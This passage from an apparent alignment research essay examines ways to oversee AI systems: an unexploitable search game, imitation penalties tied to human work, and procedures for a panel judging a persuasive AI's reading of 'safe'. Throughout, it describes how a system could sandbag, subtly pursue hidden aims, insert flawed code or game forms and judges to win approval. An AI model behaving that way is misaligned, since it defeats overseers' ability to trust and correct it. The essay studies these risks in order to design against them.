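The proof assumes unlimited computing power, and Pfau and Irving note that its solution is the same as that of existing methods that simply reward randomness. In practice, those methods have a weakness: a system can look random by varying only the names of a program's variables. Pfau and Irving hope to avoid this by limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, because no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming.

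### Objections, and staying close to human work

Commenters raised several problems with the proposal. One said that the research example is really sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a judge comparing two pieces of advice would prefer the one that mentions an overlooked flaw. If so, Pfau and Irving's problem would arise mainly when an output does well on everything people can check while very subtly pursuing something else.

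The same commenter's stronger objection was that Bob can reverse his labels. If Alice is always nice, Bob can label niceness "evil" and win by producing something nasty that scores as well. The game might then teach a harmless Alice to do harm half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's useful rules have nothing to do with safety, and that harmful aims are hard to satisfy together without a visible loss of reward. Alice would have to divide her effort among many aims, so she couldn't pursue any one of them from task to task. According to the same reply, though, ruling out harm altogether needs a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code. The proposal therefore seems better suited to preventing coordinated harm than harm in general.

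Unexploitable search also lacks evidence. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists tests of it among the questions with no known earlier work. In the discussion, a reply to one commenter described a test that would be convincing, in which a model is trained to write vulnerable code and then trained further on the game, to see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal. Current models may find it difficult even to choose evenly among options. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models do this worse after developers train them to be helpful assistants.

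The objector preferred to keep the system close to what a person would do. A person takes over some of the system's work partway through and continues it, a second AI learns to imitate such continuations, and training penalises the system for departing from the imitation. In general, if π₀(y) is the probability that the reference gives to output y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

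π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference. If engineers would choose design A nine times as often as design B, so will the system, whatever it might gain from B.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains why this should help. People choose a measure of success because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour, and it may stop tracking that when a system behaves differently. The reply to the objector was that this method may limit the system to human ability and needs a steady supply of human work, both of which are problems for AI research beyond human level.

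Imitation is also least reliable where the work is new. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, shows that an imitator uncertain about what a trusted person would do gives some probability to things the person would never do, and that a system in training can exploit this. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that requests help when it is uncertain. This amounts to applying a conservative concept to behaviour, and it has the same drawback. The imitator may rule out so much that no policy can stay close to it, and people may have to keep answering its requests.

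*Catastrophic Goodhart* adds that if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a system can earn a very high reward despite the penalty without being more useful. The reward models it measured did not seem to make such errors, but future ones might.

### From choosing solutions to choosing readings

A persuader that picks a reading of "safe" exploits the same sort of freedom as a system that picks among ten good programs. In both cases past judgements permit several options, and the danger is that the system will choose the one that serves its interests. If the panel chose its reading at random, the verdict couldn't depend on which reading the persuader wanted.

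But the symmetric-solutions assumption mostly fails for readings of open concepts. A flawed program and its sound counterpart earn about the same reward, so training doesn't favour the flawed one. Different readings of "safe" lead to different verdicts, and the verdict is the reward. If the looser reading gets a controller approved and the stricter one doesn't, Alice has no equally rewarded alternative to switch to. There may also be no good half, since competent people could accept either reading.

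Random readings would also treat similar cases differently. Half of the controllers without an override would pass and half would fail, which would be hard to justify to either group. The panel could draw a reading once and keep it, but the persuader would then design for that reading. *Friend or Foe* (2025) formally models delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown, including a decision-maker who settles exact ties at random, regardless of what the AI has done. The AI can't exploit this lottery, and the effect is much like reducing its abilities. An oversight panel would need to keep the same draw for each question, or the persuader could keep submitting new versions of the same controller until one passed.

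Keeping the system close to human work transfers better, at least to the choice of case. A controller that engineers might have designed anyway probably has an override, so past use is more likely to settle its case. Like refusal, this protection deprives the panel of many of the novel designs. For the choice of reading, how close the system stays to human work depends on how much reward is at stake. Suppose engineers would use the loose reading 10% of the time, and it earns 1 unit more reward than the strict one. The formula then gives the system a 45% chance of using the loose reading if β is 0.5, and an 86% chance if β is 0.25.

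The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that penalizing this divergence mostly affects a model's sentences and does little to restrain its plans. If that is right, a persuasive model could argue for a strained reading of "safe" in prose that any engineer might have written.

### Limiting what the judge reads

The panel can also restrict how the persuader communicates with it. One option is to require short submissions, but when an AI was held to human length and speed, it lost only its lead over coached debaters and was still persuasive. Short submissions also leave an honest side less room to explain an ambiguous word, as happened in OpenAI's physics debates. It makes more sense to limit the argument than the evidence. For example, the persuader could attach all its test data but have only 200 words to explain why the controller is safe.

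A fixed format restricts the persuader further by letting it fill in only the failure rate, the length of any warning and the means by which an operator can stop the machine. This leaves little space for a persuasive definition. Taylor and colleagues discuss a related idea from Christiano, in which a system submits a report along with its work to help the overseer assess it. With a story, for example, the report would list the works that the story copies from. They point out that nobody knows what kind of report would be enough if the system can misbehave in a way its overseers never considered. A form has the same limitation, because it will have no box for an override if its designers assumed every controller would have one. An engineer with no stake in the outcome could add a list of every way the new controller differs from those already certified.

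Panel members could also study the completed form and the test data, then each privately record a verdict and a reason before reading the system's argument. Anyone who changed their mind after reading it would have to write down why. If a panel of nine goes from four votes for "safe" to seven, the three explanations show whether the members learned a fact about the controller or adopted a new interpretation of the word. The panel might accept the new facts and send the new interpretation to people who haven't seen the case.

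If the early verdicts split four to five before anyone has argued, that is also some evidence that the case is open, and the persuader had less opportunity to produce or hide the split. The panel could adopt a rule of abstaining when the early verdicts split this closely.

This procedure is a proposal, and it would sometimes exclude a good argument from an honest innovator. It also lets the persuader choose what to submit. If training rewards the early verdicts, the persuader will learn to design controllers that look safe on the form, and a reviewer who sees only the form may never ask about anything else.
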